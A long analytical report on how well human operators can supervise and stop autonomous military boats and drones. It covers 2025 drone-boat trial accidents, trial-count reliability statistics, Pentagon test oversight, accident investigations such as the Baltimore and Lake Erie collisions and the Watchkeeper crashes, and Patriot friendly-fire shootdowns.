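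The moving boat should have avoided the stationary Corsair, whatever had caused the Corsair to stall. The moving boat's sensors may have missed the Corsair, its software may have failed to react, or someone may have been steering it. Reuters doesn't report whether anyone tried to stop it or how much warning they had. Everyone may have been looking at the stalled boat, though no public evidence confirms this.

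After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause shows that officials were worried, but it doesn't establish that L3Harris software caused the collision. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. At least one other trial, an endurance test near Baltimore, ended in a collision.

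In May 2025, before either accident, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs, idled, and drifted in the way of other vessels in the exercise. Personnel worked through the night and were towing boats until 9 a.m. Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported this in the Wall Street Journal (November 2025), as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the fault idled more than a dozen boats.

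The designers may well have intended the boats to idle when the software could not accept an order. Idling is a reasonable safe state for one boat in open water, but a dozen boats idling at night during an exercise are a hazard, and they have to be towed. A navy with only one recovery boat for each group would not be ready to tow that many.

The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. In a routine report, however, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected immediately. Anduril gave a much milder account, saying that several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed.

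No published account of these three events describes a remote command that ended the danger. Crews towed the boats in May, other captains drove in to help in June, and the boats collided in July. This doesn't mean remote commands usually fail, because a trial in which an operator stops a boat without incident makes no headlines and probably leaves no public record.

### Safety pilots and falling drones

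In the best-known air trial, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California in 2023. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disable the software, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed to do so during the dogfights.

Zero interventions is an impressive result in a fast and dangerous task, and a more useful measure than a percentage of flying time. But DARPA's statement covers only the dogfights, which were part of a series of 21 test flights. The pilots also had advantages over a remote boat operator. They could feel the aircraft move, had only one aircraft to watch, and needed no radio link to take over.

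Small drones have fared worse. One of Anduril's Altius drones fell 2.4 kilometres to the ground at a US Air Force base in Florida, and another spiralled down and crashed. One of its Ghost X helicopters went into an unstable spin while soldiers were training in Germany in January 2025. Chomsky describes these cases and the company's reply in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. None of the accounts there mentions an operator trying to recover the aircraft, and an operator may be able to do little once a small drone is spinning.

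Anduril's reply describes one successful intervention. During routine checks at a separate site, staff found that a software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. Because they found the fault on the ground, they had more than a few seconds to respond. They paused a demonstration, fixed the fault and flew two days later.

An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may be true, but a reader can't calculate a failure rate from it. Two crashes in 200 comparable flights would support a claim that the drone crashes less than about 3% of the time. Hundreds of tests wouldn't support that claim if they involved different products, software and aims, and Anduril has not published a list of tests that would show whether they did.

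### Results from 2026

In August 2026 the shipbuilder HII completed a Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) test programme for Watcher, a small, fast boat meant to intercept other vessels for the US Marine Corps. According to Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026), the programme used two boats, and government staff led some of the assessments. The assessments covered autonomous behaviour, rough water and degraded conditions. HII said Watcher had met the programme's main technical objectives.

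DIU concluded that Watcher was suitable for missions that include crossing hundreds of miles of contested water, loitering, and sprinting to intercept a manoeuvring, uncooperative vessel. Such an interception would be a valuable test, since most trials use cooperative traffic. But the published account does not make clear how many interceptions the boats attempted or how many succeeded, and it gives no count of human interventions. It therefore does not show how reliably the boats can intercept a vessel without an operator's help.

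Some of the systems that had trouble in 2025 have since progressed. Barrett's *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise. A year earlier, according to Manson, the officials behind the Pentagon's drone-buying programme had not been comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. Anduril's Lattice software also returned to sea. Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026) describes a successful demonstration off California in which Lattice worked with software from the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai.

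The most ambitious step came on 8 October, when the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts deployed with a medium uncrewed vessel. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao called it a first for a carrier strike group (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). The Navy would not identify the vessel, but it is probably Seahawk, Sea Hunter's sister ship, because a Leidos press release had placed Seahawk with that group a month earlier (Seapower Magazine, 2026, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group*). Later in October, the Navy asked for such vessels to have a more visible role (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*).

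A long deployment exposes a vessel to weather, traffic and wear that a two-week trial can't reproduce. But a vessel deployed with a strike group has help close by, as Sea Hunter did, because sailors from the group can board it if it breaks down. If the Navy recorded each boarding and each remote command, it could learn more from the deployment than from all the earlier voyages together. The Navy won't name the vessel, so it is unlikely to publish those records soon.

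### How much a trial without failures proves

The rule of 59 successes in a row applies to test stops at sea as well as to operators in a simulator. A boat that stops correctly 95% of the time has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing all 59 tests, and a less reliable boat has an even lower chance.

Higher reliability takes far more trials, and each failure adds to the number:

| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
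|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate of no more than about 3/*n*. This approximation works well above about 30 trials.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a trial. If each Overlord transit is one trial and both succeeded, two successes support a reliability of only about 22%. Meetings with other ships would be a better unit for judging collision avoidance, and there may have been hundreds, which would make the evidence much stronger. But the Navy hasn't published how many ships Ranger and Nomad met or how close they came.

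Endurance is naturally measured in whole patrols. The naval vessels Roa describes may have to run for 30 days with nobody aboard. Showing that such a vessel finishes at least 90% of its patrols would take 29 patrols in a row without a failure. That is more than two years of continuous sailing for one vessel, though several vessels could share the patrols. No public trial of a medium or large uncrewed vessel comes anywhere near this much sailing without a failure.

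The table also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions the boat will face. Both assumptions are doubtful at sea. Thirty boats running the same software on the same morning are closer to one trial than to thirty, as the Lattice failure showed, and the same is true of one boat that passes the same buoy thirty times.

Software updates cause a different problem, because a trial tests only the version running that day. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the code changes. If a team runs ten trials a week and updates the software every two weeks, no version gets more than 20 trials, which can support a reliability of only about 86%. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over its 21 flights, so even 21 perfect flights would have been tests of several versions of the software.

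In practice, engineers don't discard all their old test evidence after an update. A new chart display shouldn't affect the brakes, and they can rerun thousands of simulated encounters overnight to check whether the update broke anything. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires weapons testers to check after a change that critical safety features still work. But engineers still have to judge which old evidence applies, and parts of a system can interact in ways nobody expected, as happened on the L3Harris boat.

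Fixing a fault also affects how many trials are needed. If a boat fails once in 60 trials and engineers correct the cause, they can count the failure and continue to 93 trials in total, or treat the corrected boat as new and run 59 more. They can't drop the failure and still count the 59 successes. A company that describes each failure as "since fixed" is often doing roughly that.

Trials held mostly in calm water overstate how reliable a system will be in rougher seas. For example, a boat's collision avoidance might work 99.9% of the time in calm seas but only 80% of the time in rough ones, where waves hide small vessels from its radar. If one trial in 20 took place in rough water, the overall success rate would be about 99%. A navy that patrolled in rough water half the time would get about 90%, or ten failures in every 100 encounters instead of one. Reporting results separately for each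 condition avoids this problem, but requires enough trials in each.

Cooperative traffic has a similar effect. In many trials the other vessels belong to the test team, follow a script and will turn away if something goes wrong, while a fishing crew hauling nets does none of this. An enemy is worse, since it can look for the one approach that the software handles badly and use it every time. Random trials cannot give a success rate against an opponent who chooses the conditions, so testers need a team that tries to defeat the boat.

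Interventions also make software failures hard to count, because when a safety observer takes over, nobody finds out whether the software would have avoided the collision by itself. Testers who count every takeover as a software failure penalize cautious observers, but ignoring takeovers would leave out the most important cases. Testers can address this by saving the sensor data and replaying the last minute in a simulator without the takeover.

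### Who checks the tests

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Navy had not set criteria for evaluating its uncrewed prototypes. This may help explain why the Overlord announcements gave distances rather than counts of human takeovers, since the Navy had little reason to count takeovers if it hadn't decided how many would be too many.

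The Pentagon has since written more guidance. A manual from December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions. A guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing, which is done earlier, while engineers are still changing the design. The general approach is to test a system throughout its life, which works better than a single test before it enters service when the software keeps changing.

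In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors for support. The office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary. In his memo, Hegseth described much of the office's work as redundant and said the change would save more than $300 million a year.

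The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, so the complaint of duplication has some merit, but those organisations belong to the services that want the equipment. An independent office is most useful when a programme is rushed, as the drone-boat programme was in 2025, with an August deadline for delivering thousands of drones. The staff cut also came as the work was growing, since continuous testing takes more people than a single test. A smaller staff can still set standards but can watch fewer trials, and the 2025 accidents became public mainly through leaks.

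### Testing fast and accepting losses

Anduril defends its record by arguing that it improves by failing. "We do fail … a lot", the company wrote, pointing to thousands of tests a year by more than 200 engineers at six sites. It quotes the view that an "85 percent solution" today is better for the forces than a perfect one that arrives too late. Hart, who co-wrote a book with the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, similarly argues that an explosion on a test range is better than one on a battlefield, and that testing to failure helped the United States build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

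Both have a commercial or professional interest in the argument, but the arithmetic partly supports them. A programme that runs 20 careful trials a year would need 15 years to reach 299 trials. One that runs 20 a week would need less than four months, but could keep up that pace only if it accepted losing a few boats. Uncrewed boats make such losses acceptable because a sinking costs money but doesn't endanger a crew, as it would on a crewed ship.

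That last point holds only if people stay out of the way, and in 2025 they often could not. The captain who ended up in the water in June was on a support boat, and the crews towing boats through the night in May were at some risk. Anduril compares its setbacks to a SpaceX rocket blowing up on launch, but a harbour full of towboats lacks the safeguards of a launch site, which keeps everyone at a distance and has an independent system for destroying the rocket. Accepting the loss of hardware is a reasonable policy, but it should come with a much stricter rule about risk to people.

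Fast testing also teaches less if nobody wants to hear about the failures. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press was "what happens when you disrupt an industry", and that established companies were trying to undermine a newcomer. Competitors may well have helped reporters, but the harshest criticism of the May exercise came from four sailors in an official report, which a programme that learns from failure ought to value more than almost any other document it has. After the June accident, by contrast, rival companies agreed to share safety lessons, as the argument for fast testing requires.

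Whether 85% is good enough depends on the function. It may be excellent for a cheap attack drone that a navy sends out by the dozen, but it means that the command to stop a boat heading towards a swimmer would fail about one time in seven. A navy can let the navigation software improve through trial and error while insisting on a stop system that works nearly every time, provided that the stop system is separate and rarely changes.

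Stop commands are also easy to test. Ten boats each making ten stops a day would complete 300 in three days without losing anything. The tests would have to include stops in rough water, with weak radio signals and at full speed, and some should come without warning to the operator. The results would be more useful to a certifier than another 4,000 miles at 98%.

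## What accident investigations found

An emergency stop can pass hundreds of tests and still be useless in an accident if nobody is watching to use it. Accident investigations are the best record of how that happens, because investigators can question the crew, read the logs and put events in order, sometimes to the minute. So far there are only a few official reports on uncrewed boats. Two US collisions in August 2024, three days apart, are the most useful cases, and older aircraft accidents illustrate some failures that the boat collisions do not.

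### Three minutes in Baltimore

On 7 August 2024 an uncrewed boat called VICAR 602 hit a rowing scull, a light and narrow racing boat, in Baltimore. VICAR 602 was a reconnaissance craft awaiting delivery under a government contract. The US Coast Guard investigated the collision and set out its conclusions in January and March 2026. The main events took four minutes:

- **07:57** Both of the people watching the boat turned away.
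- **08:00** The boat hit the scull.
- **08:01** After a scream, the engine went into neutral.

The emergency stop was available throughout, but the intervention failed at the first step because nobody noticed the scull. Once the scream alerted the crew, the other four steps took about a minute, perhaps less, because the times are given only to the nearest minute. Even at 5 knots, a boat covers about 460 metres in three minutes, so a crew that had kept watching would probably have had time to stop. The people in the scull may have had no better view of the danger, because rowers normally face backwards.

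Several earlier decisions had made those three minutes dangerous. The boat's collision avoidance was disabled, so the software would not turn or stop for the scull. The crew had shrunk from three people to two, and an unqualified intern had been left in control. The boat was also in a location that nobody had approved.

An approved location might have had no rowers, and a third person might have kept looking ahead. If collision avoidance had been working, the software might have reacted while both watchers were turned away. These protections were already gone before either watcher looked away, so their inattention alone does not explain the accident.

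The accident also shows that a second watcher may miss what the first misses, because people who work side by side tend to look at the same screen, the same fault or each other. A crew can reduce this risk by giving one person no task except lookout.

An alarm could check that somebody is paying attention, but its reset interval would have to be short. Merchant ships carry a bridge alarm that the officer on watch must reset every 3 to 12 minutes. Even at the 3-minute setting, an alarm last reset at 07:57 would have started only at about the moment of the collision. A small boat among other traffic needs an interval shorter than the time available to stop, which was 43 seconds in the earlier worked example. But pressing a button every 30 seconds soon becomes a reflex, so it doesn't prove that anyone is looking at the water. A better design might stop the boat whenever its collision avoidance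 is off and the operator has not responded in time.

The accident shows why a certifier should give no credit for a working emergency stop alone. The safety case also has to show who will be watching, what other duties they will have, and whether the boat is allowed to keep moving if they stop watching. With its collision avoidance turned off, the boat in Baltimore should have had a larger crew or a lower speed, but its crew had become smaller.

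### The research boat that nobody saw

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motor boat ran over an uncrewed civilian research vessel on Lake Erie, about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency. According to WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*, NOAA used it to collect data and planned to monitor the lake for harmful algal blooms.

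The vessel was a SeaTrac SP-48, just under 16 feet (5 metres) long and shaped like a surfboard. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that its remote pilot was working from home and that its navigation cameras were off. The motor boat was travelling at about 20 knots when it hit the research vessel at about 7.12 p.m. The impact threw the motor boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and the wreck jammed in one of the propellers. The operator got up and pulled both throttles to stop. The accident destroyed the research vessel, worth about $186,000, and did about $100,000 of damage to the motor boat.

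The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in October 2026. At the time of the collision, the vessel was in a mode called "adapted hold", which automatically returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from its position (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The vessel couldn't assess other traffic or steer to avoid it. The pilot ashore was monitoring it passively, which the NTSB found insufficient in an area that many recreational boats use, so the vessel in effect had no proper lookout.

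The intervention on Lake Erie also failed at the noticing step, but for a different reason than in Baltimore, where the watchers could have seen the scull if they had looked. The pilot had turned off the cameras or left them off, and the motor boat was not broadcasting its position by AIS, the radio system that ships use to identify themselves. Even a pilot who watched the display constantly would have had little chance of knowing that the boat was coming.

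With the cameras on, an attentive pilot might have prevented the collision. If the research vessel could move at 2 knots, about 1 metre a second, and needed to move 10 metres, it would have taken about 10 seconds to get clear. If the pilot also took 37 seconds to respond, as in the earlier example, the motor boat would have had to be about 480 metres away when it first came into view. A 45-foot motor boat is easy to see at that distance, although waves about a metre high would have hidden it from a low camera some of the time. The pilot would also have needed to look at the picture within a few seconds of the boat's appearance, and passive monitoring does not ensure that.

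The motor boat's operator had six decades of experience but little chance of seeing the research vessel. Only about a foot of its hull was above the water, and the waves were about three feet high. The vessel had no horn or other sound signal, and its fibreglass hull would have reflected little radar energy even if the motor boat's radar had been on. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed the vessel's position, but the motor boat was running without AIS, radar or a chart plotter, which was legal for a boat of its size.

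A remote pilot can't rely on another boat's crew to make up for a poor lookout, since that crew may be unable to see the uncrewed vessel. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a similar accident near a wind farm. The crew transfer vessel, which carries wind farm workers, was reportedly heading into sun glare on the water when it hit a low USV, which sank immediately. CHIRP is a confidential reporting programme and did not carry out a full investigation, so its account is weaker evidence than the NTSB's. In both accounts, though, the main problem was a low hull that the other boat's crew did not see.

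Identifying the wreck also took time. The two vessels went ashore stuck together, and WTOL reported that the craft found under the motor boat on Monday morning, two days after the collision, was at first unidentified. Several agencies responded before NOAA claimed it. The Coast Guard was still asking for details of its operation, lighting and collision avoidance on 12 August, according to NOAA (2024). A telephone number on the hull would have made identification much easier. Such a number would matter even more on an armed boat, because the people who found it would need to know quickly whether it was dangerous.

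### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made six recommendations, which Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, lists. The first two are for the Coast Guard, the next three for NOAA and the last for the vessel's manufacturer, SeaTrac Systems:

1. Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, covering visibility and collision avoidance.
2. Put those standards into federal regulations.
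3. Require uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate.
4. Test whether other boaters can detect them.
5. Require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
6. Redesign the SP-48, as far as practicable, to make it easier to see.

The fifth recommendation is the most useful for navies. The pilot had to watch for every other boat on the lake because adapted hold did not avoid traffic, although a vessel that returns to its position automatically can seem to need little supervision. A control centre could list what the software will not do in each mode and use that list to decide how many vessels each operator supervises. For example, one person might supervise ten vessels in open water if they can avoid traffic, but only one near a marina if it cannot.

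The visibility recommendations are harder for a navy to follow, because a low hull with little radar return helps a boat hide from an enemy but also makes it hard for a ferry captain to see. In peacetime waters, a navy could fit a mast with lights, a radar reflector and an AIS transmitter, and remove or switch them off for missions that require concealment. On those missions, operators would have to watch more closely, since other crews could no longer help avoid a collision.

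The fourth recommendation is easy to carry out. A test team could anchor the vessel, ask boat operators who don't know where it is to drive through the area, and record how far away each operator is when they first see it. Testing in glare, rough water and dusk would matter most, because the two low vessels were hit in roughly those conditions. The recorded distances would complement the detection distance of the vessel's own cameras.

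### How far Coast Guard authority reaches

The NTSB can only recommend changes. The Coast Guard has to turn them into rules, and it has been slow to act on uncrewed vessels. According to the NTSB, the Coast Guard drafted a circular on best practices for autonomous and uncrewed vessels in September 2020 and has been drafting an internal instruction on autonomous and remotely controlled vessels since July 2021. Both were meant to set out definitions, responsibilities and ways of reducing risk, but the Coast Guard had issued neither when the NTSB published its report, more than five years after the circular was drafted.

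When VICAR 602 hit the scull, the Coast Guard therefore had no published policy on how many people should watch such a boat or how qualified they should be. It could still judge the collision under the ordinary navigation rules, which require every vessel to keep a proper lookout. Those rules leave the crew to decide how to do that, and they don't specify whether a person on shore with a camera feed counts as a lookout or how often that person must look.

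Swanson describes a study in which a Coast Guard officer argued that uncrewed vessels break existing regulations on keeping a proper watch. The argument is strong for the Lake Erie vessel, which had no camera on and could not react to traffic on its own. It is weaker for a boat with several working cameras and an operator who only watches them, because that operator may see more than a tired sailor at the wheel. A standard for what a lookout must be able to detect, and how soon, would be more useful than a debate over whether the lookout must be aboard.

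New federal regulations might not apply to naval boats. US shipping law exempts most vessels that the government owns and operates from the rules the Coast Guard enforces on private vessels, though not from the collision rules. VICAR 602 fell between the two categories because it was meant for a government customer but had not been delivered. A boat could come under different safety rules the day after delivery, even with the same crew. A navy can close this gap by writing the contract so that the builder must follow the navy's own rules on crewing and approved areas from the first day the boat is afloat.

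### When the crew overrode a machine that was right

People did too little in both boat accidents, but too much in the loss of a British Army drone in Wales on 13 June 2018. The drone, WK050, was a Watchkeeper, a large reconnaissance aircraft made by Thales that takes off and lands automatically while a crew supervises from the ground.

Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reports that the drone touched down beyond its planned point at an airfield near Aberporth, and its computer did not register the landing. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the system automatically abandoned the landing, powered up the engine and climbed away for another attempt (a go-around). The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond the intended landing place.

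The report concluded that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have made another approach. Forces News gives the condition as "had the crew … taken control", but this makes sense only if a "not" is missing, since cutting the engine stopped the climb. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018), a volunteer-edited database entry, also attributes the accident to a loss of control after a manual override during an automatic go-around, but it relies on news reports and so doesn't independently confirm the cause.

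Here the crew noticed that something was wrong, the command reached the drone and the engine stopped at once. The intervention failed at either the understanding or the decision step. The pilot may not have realised that a go-around had begun, or may have realised it and thought it would fail. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened.

The pilot's command would have been sensible a few seconds earlier. Cutting the engine stops a drone that is rolling towards the end of a runway, but makes it crash if it is already climbing at a height of 12 metres. A pilot who decides while the drone is on the runway and acts a moment later can therefore give the right command too late. The same can happen when an operator orders an emergency stop to keep a boat out of a shipping lane, if the boat is already in the middle of the lane when its engine stops.

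With the drone climbing, cutting the engine needlessly would have destroyed the aircraft. If the drone was really out of control, cutting the engine might have saved people on the ground, and the override threshold would then have been low enough for even a modest probability of a fault to justify the cut. But by waiting a few more seconds, the pilot could have seen whether the go-around was working and let the drone gain height, which usually leaves more choices. Training for such systems should teach crews when to leave a surprising manoeuvre alone, as well as how to interrupt it.

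Programming this aircraft to block an engine cut in flight would be risky, because its computer had just mistaken a landing for continued flight. A block that used the same information would have stopped the pilot from cutting the engine on the runway, when it was the right thing to do. Asking the pilot to confirm the command would be safer, but would take a second or two longer.

The same computer had made the reverse mistake four years earlier. On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was landing a Watchkeeper at the same airfield, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal, citing the official inquiry, reported that the computer wrongly indicated in turbulent weather that the drone had touched the runway. The computer pushed the nose down, as it would to slow the drone after landing, and the drone dived into the ground.

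The system also indicated to the crew that the drone had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency, then tried to cut the engine, which had no effect. The crew had failed to notice the problem, but greater vigilance would hardly have helped because the display showed a normal landing. They needed a source of information that did not depend on the system's faulty landing detection, such as a camera on the runway or an observer with a radio.

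Two more Watchkeepers crashed, on 3 February and 24 March 2017. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety investigator and regulator, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked. He also complained of "a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper", according to Janes. If the manufacturer and the ministry didn't fully understand the system, a pilot with a few seconds to interpret it was in a much worse position. His criticism was about the 2017 crashes, but it applies equally to the 2018 engine cut.

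### The Fire Scout that missed its turn for home

A remote crew can notice and understand a problem and still be unable to send a command. In August 2010 the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from an airfield in Maryland. The helicopter should have flown home by itself, but because of a software fault it kept going for about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington. The operators switched to another control station, restored the link after about half an hour and brought the helicopter back safely.

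The helicopter's communications link failed, and so did the lost-link logic that should have compensated automatically. Designers had included this logic because losing a link is a common fault. Ordinary flying would not have revealed the software fault, which mattered only when the lost-link logic was needed.

The second control station saved the helicopter, but this may have been luck, because a second station would not have helped if the helicopter's own receiver had failed. The operators also had time, since a helicopter over Maryland can fly for half an hour without hitting anything, whereas a boat may have to cross a ferry route in that time. A naval control centre should still have a second station ready, with the keys and settings it needs to take control, because operators who lose control of a boat will not have time to set one up.

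### From single cases to patterns

Each of these accidents had an immediate cause in what the operator did, such as turning their head or cutting the engine hastily, and earlier causes in staffing, design or approval. Researchers compare many accident reports to see which causes recur. Grindley and colleagues at the University of Southampton did this for human factors in more than a decade of drone incidents.

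Analyzing many accidents together guards against drawing conclusions from one dramatic case. If staff shortages appear behind many different operators' mistakes, retraining the operators one at a time will not solve the problem. But the results depend on what the original investigators asked. If a report stops at "pilot error", later researchers have no information about staffing or display design to classify, so those causes will look rarer than they are.

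Sorted by the step that failed, the cases here look like this:

| Case | Step that failed | Immediate reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICAR 602, August 2024 | Notice | Both watchers had turned away, with collision avoidance disabled | Hit a rowing scull |
| NOAA vessel on Lake Erie, August 2024 | Notice | Cameras off, passive monitoring | Run over by a motor boat |
| Watchkeeper, October 2014 | Notice | The system reported a normal landing | Crashed on approach |
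| Watchkeeper WK050, June 2018 | Understand or decide | The pilot cut the engine during a go-around | Hit a tree |
| Fire Scout, August 2010 | Transmit | The link failed, and so did the return logic | Operators regained control |

The main failure in these cases was never at the fifth step, in which the platform carries out the command in time. The drone boats that rejected their inputs off California in May 2025 would count as a failure at that step.

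### Why no success rate follows

In three of the five cases, people failed to notice the problem. That 60% share can't be generalized to all failed interventions, because five cases are too few and they came to public attention for different reasons. The pattern agrees with Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, in which drones waited longest when their operators had not noticed a problem. Agreement between an experiment and real accidents is stronger evidence than either alone, and it is a good reason to spend money first on helping people notice problems.

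The more serious difficulty is that successful interventions are rarely reported. Two fleets could each have 50 collisions in a year with very different operator success rates. In the first, the software might make 1,000 dangerous errors and operators catch 950 of them (95%). In the second, it might make 100 and operators catch 50 (50%). Investigators could write 50 equally thorough accident reports on each fleet without learning which had the better operators.

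Needless overrides are missing from the record for the same reason. If an operator stops a boat that was about to turn safely, and it drifts for a minute in empty water, nobody opens an inquiry. WK050's engine cut became known because the drone hit a tree. Accident reports therefore show that a needless override and a missed one can both be disastrous, but not whether operators intervene too often or too rarely.

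Militaries also do not always disclose accidents promptly or in full. *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (The Register, 2017) reports that the two Watchkeepers lost in 2017 crashed into the sea off Wales within seven weeks of each other, but the public learned of the crashes only through an admiral's chance remark that September. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on WK050 in response to a freedom of information request, after removing material that might harm relations with allies or the contractor's commercial interests. These reasons are understandable, but another navy may need the removed technical details to avoid the same accident.

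Forces News counted five wrecked Watchkeepers in a fleet of 54, or about 9%. That is a high share of a fleet to lose, but calculating an accident rate would require the number of flights. The count also doesn't show how often crews intervened to save an aircraft.

Losses of uncrewed craft may be especially likely to go uninvestigated, because they often hurt nobody. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*, on an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized, raises the question of whether the owners had accepted a higher risk because nobody was aboard. The same attitude could lead an owner to write off a sunken boat without finding out why it sank. A wreck left adrift can still endanger other vessels, and any live electrical systems or moving parts could injure people who approach it.

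Hindsight affects even a careful investigation. The NTSB judged the Lake Erie pilot's monitoring insufficient after a collision. Another pilot may have watched a similar vessel the same way all summer without an accident, and nobody would have examined that pilot's work. Investigators can be more confident about machines than about people, because engineers can often replay a software decision from the recorded data but can't determine what a person would have noticed if the cameras had been on.

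Despite these limits, one well-documented accident can disprove a safety claim. A safety case that assumed two watchers would never look away at the same time would have to change after Baltimore, however rare such lapses are. To calculate a failure rate as well, a navy has to record uneventful watches, including the hours operators spent supervising, the number of dangerous encounters the boats had, and every command sent.

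## What combat use and friendly-fire cases show

In combat, operators often have less time than the crew in Baltimore had, and an enemy may jam their radios or hide among civilian traffic. The best public evidence of how people intervene in those conditions comes from air defence, where weapons have had automatic firing modes for decades and the loss of a friendly aircraft usually leads to an inquiry. The most useful case is the US Army's Patriot, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

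Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its operators have few chances to influence a decision in automatic mode.

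### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the computer's criteria for such a missile. The battery also sent a coded challenge through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it got no reply and the crew fired.

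The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had a procedure for flying without IFF but didn't know they needed it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own.

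The crew could have prevented the shooting by waiting, since the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

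The British board put the crew's available time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, since neither source gives a starting point. A minute is long enough to question a label on a screen, but the boat operator in the earlier time-budget example needed more than 10 seconds just to notice an obstacle.

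The US investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules therefore gave the crew no reason to use their override.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18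 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account, given by US Central Command, which ran the war. In that account, two batteries and their command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

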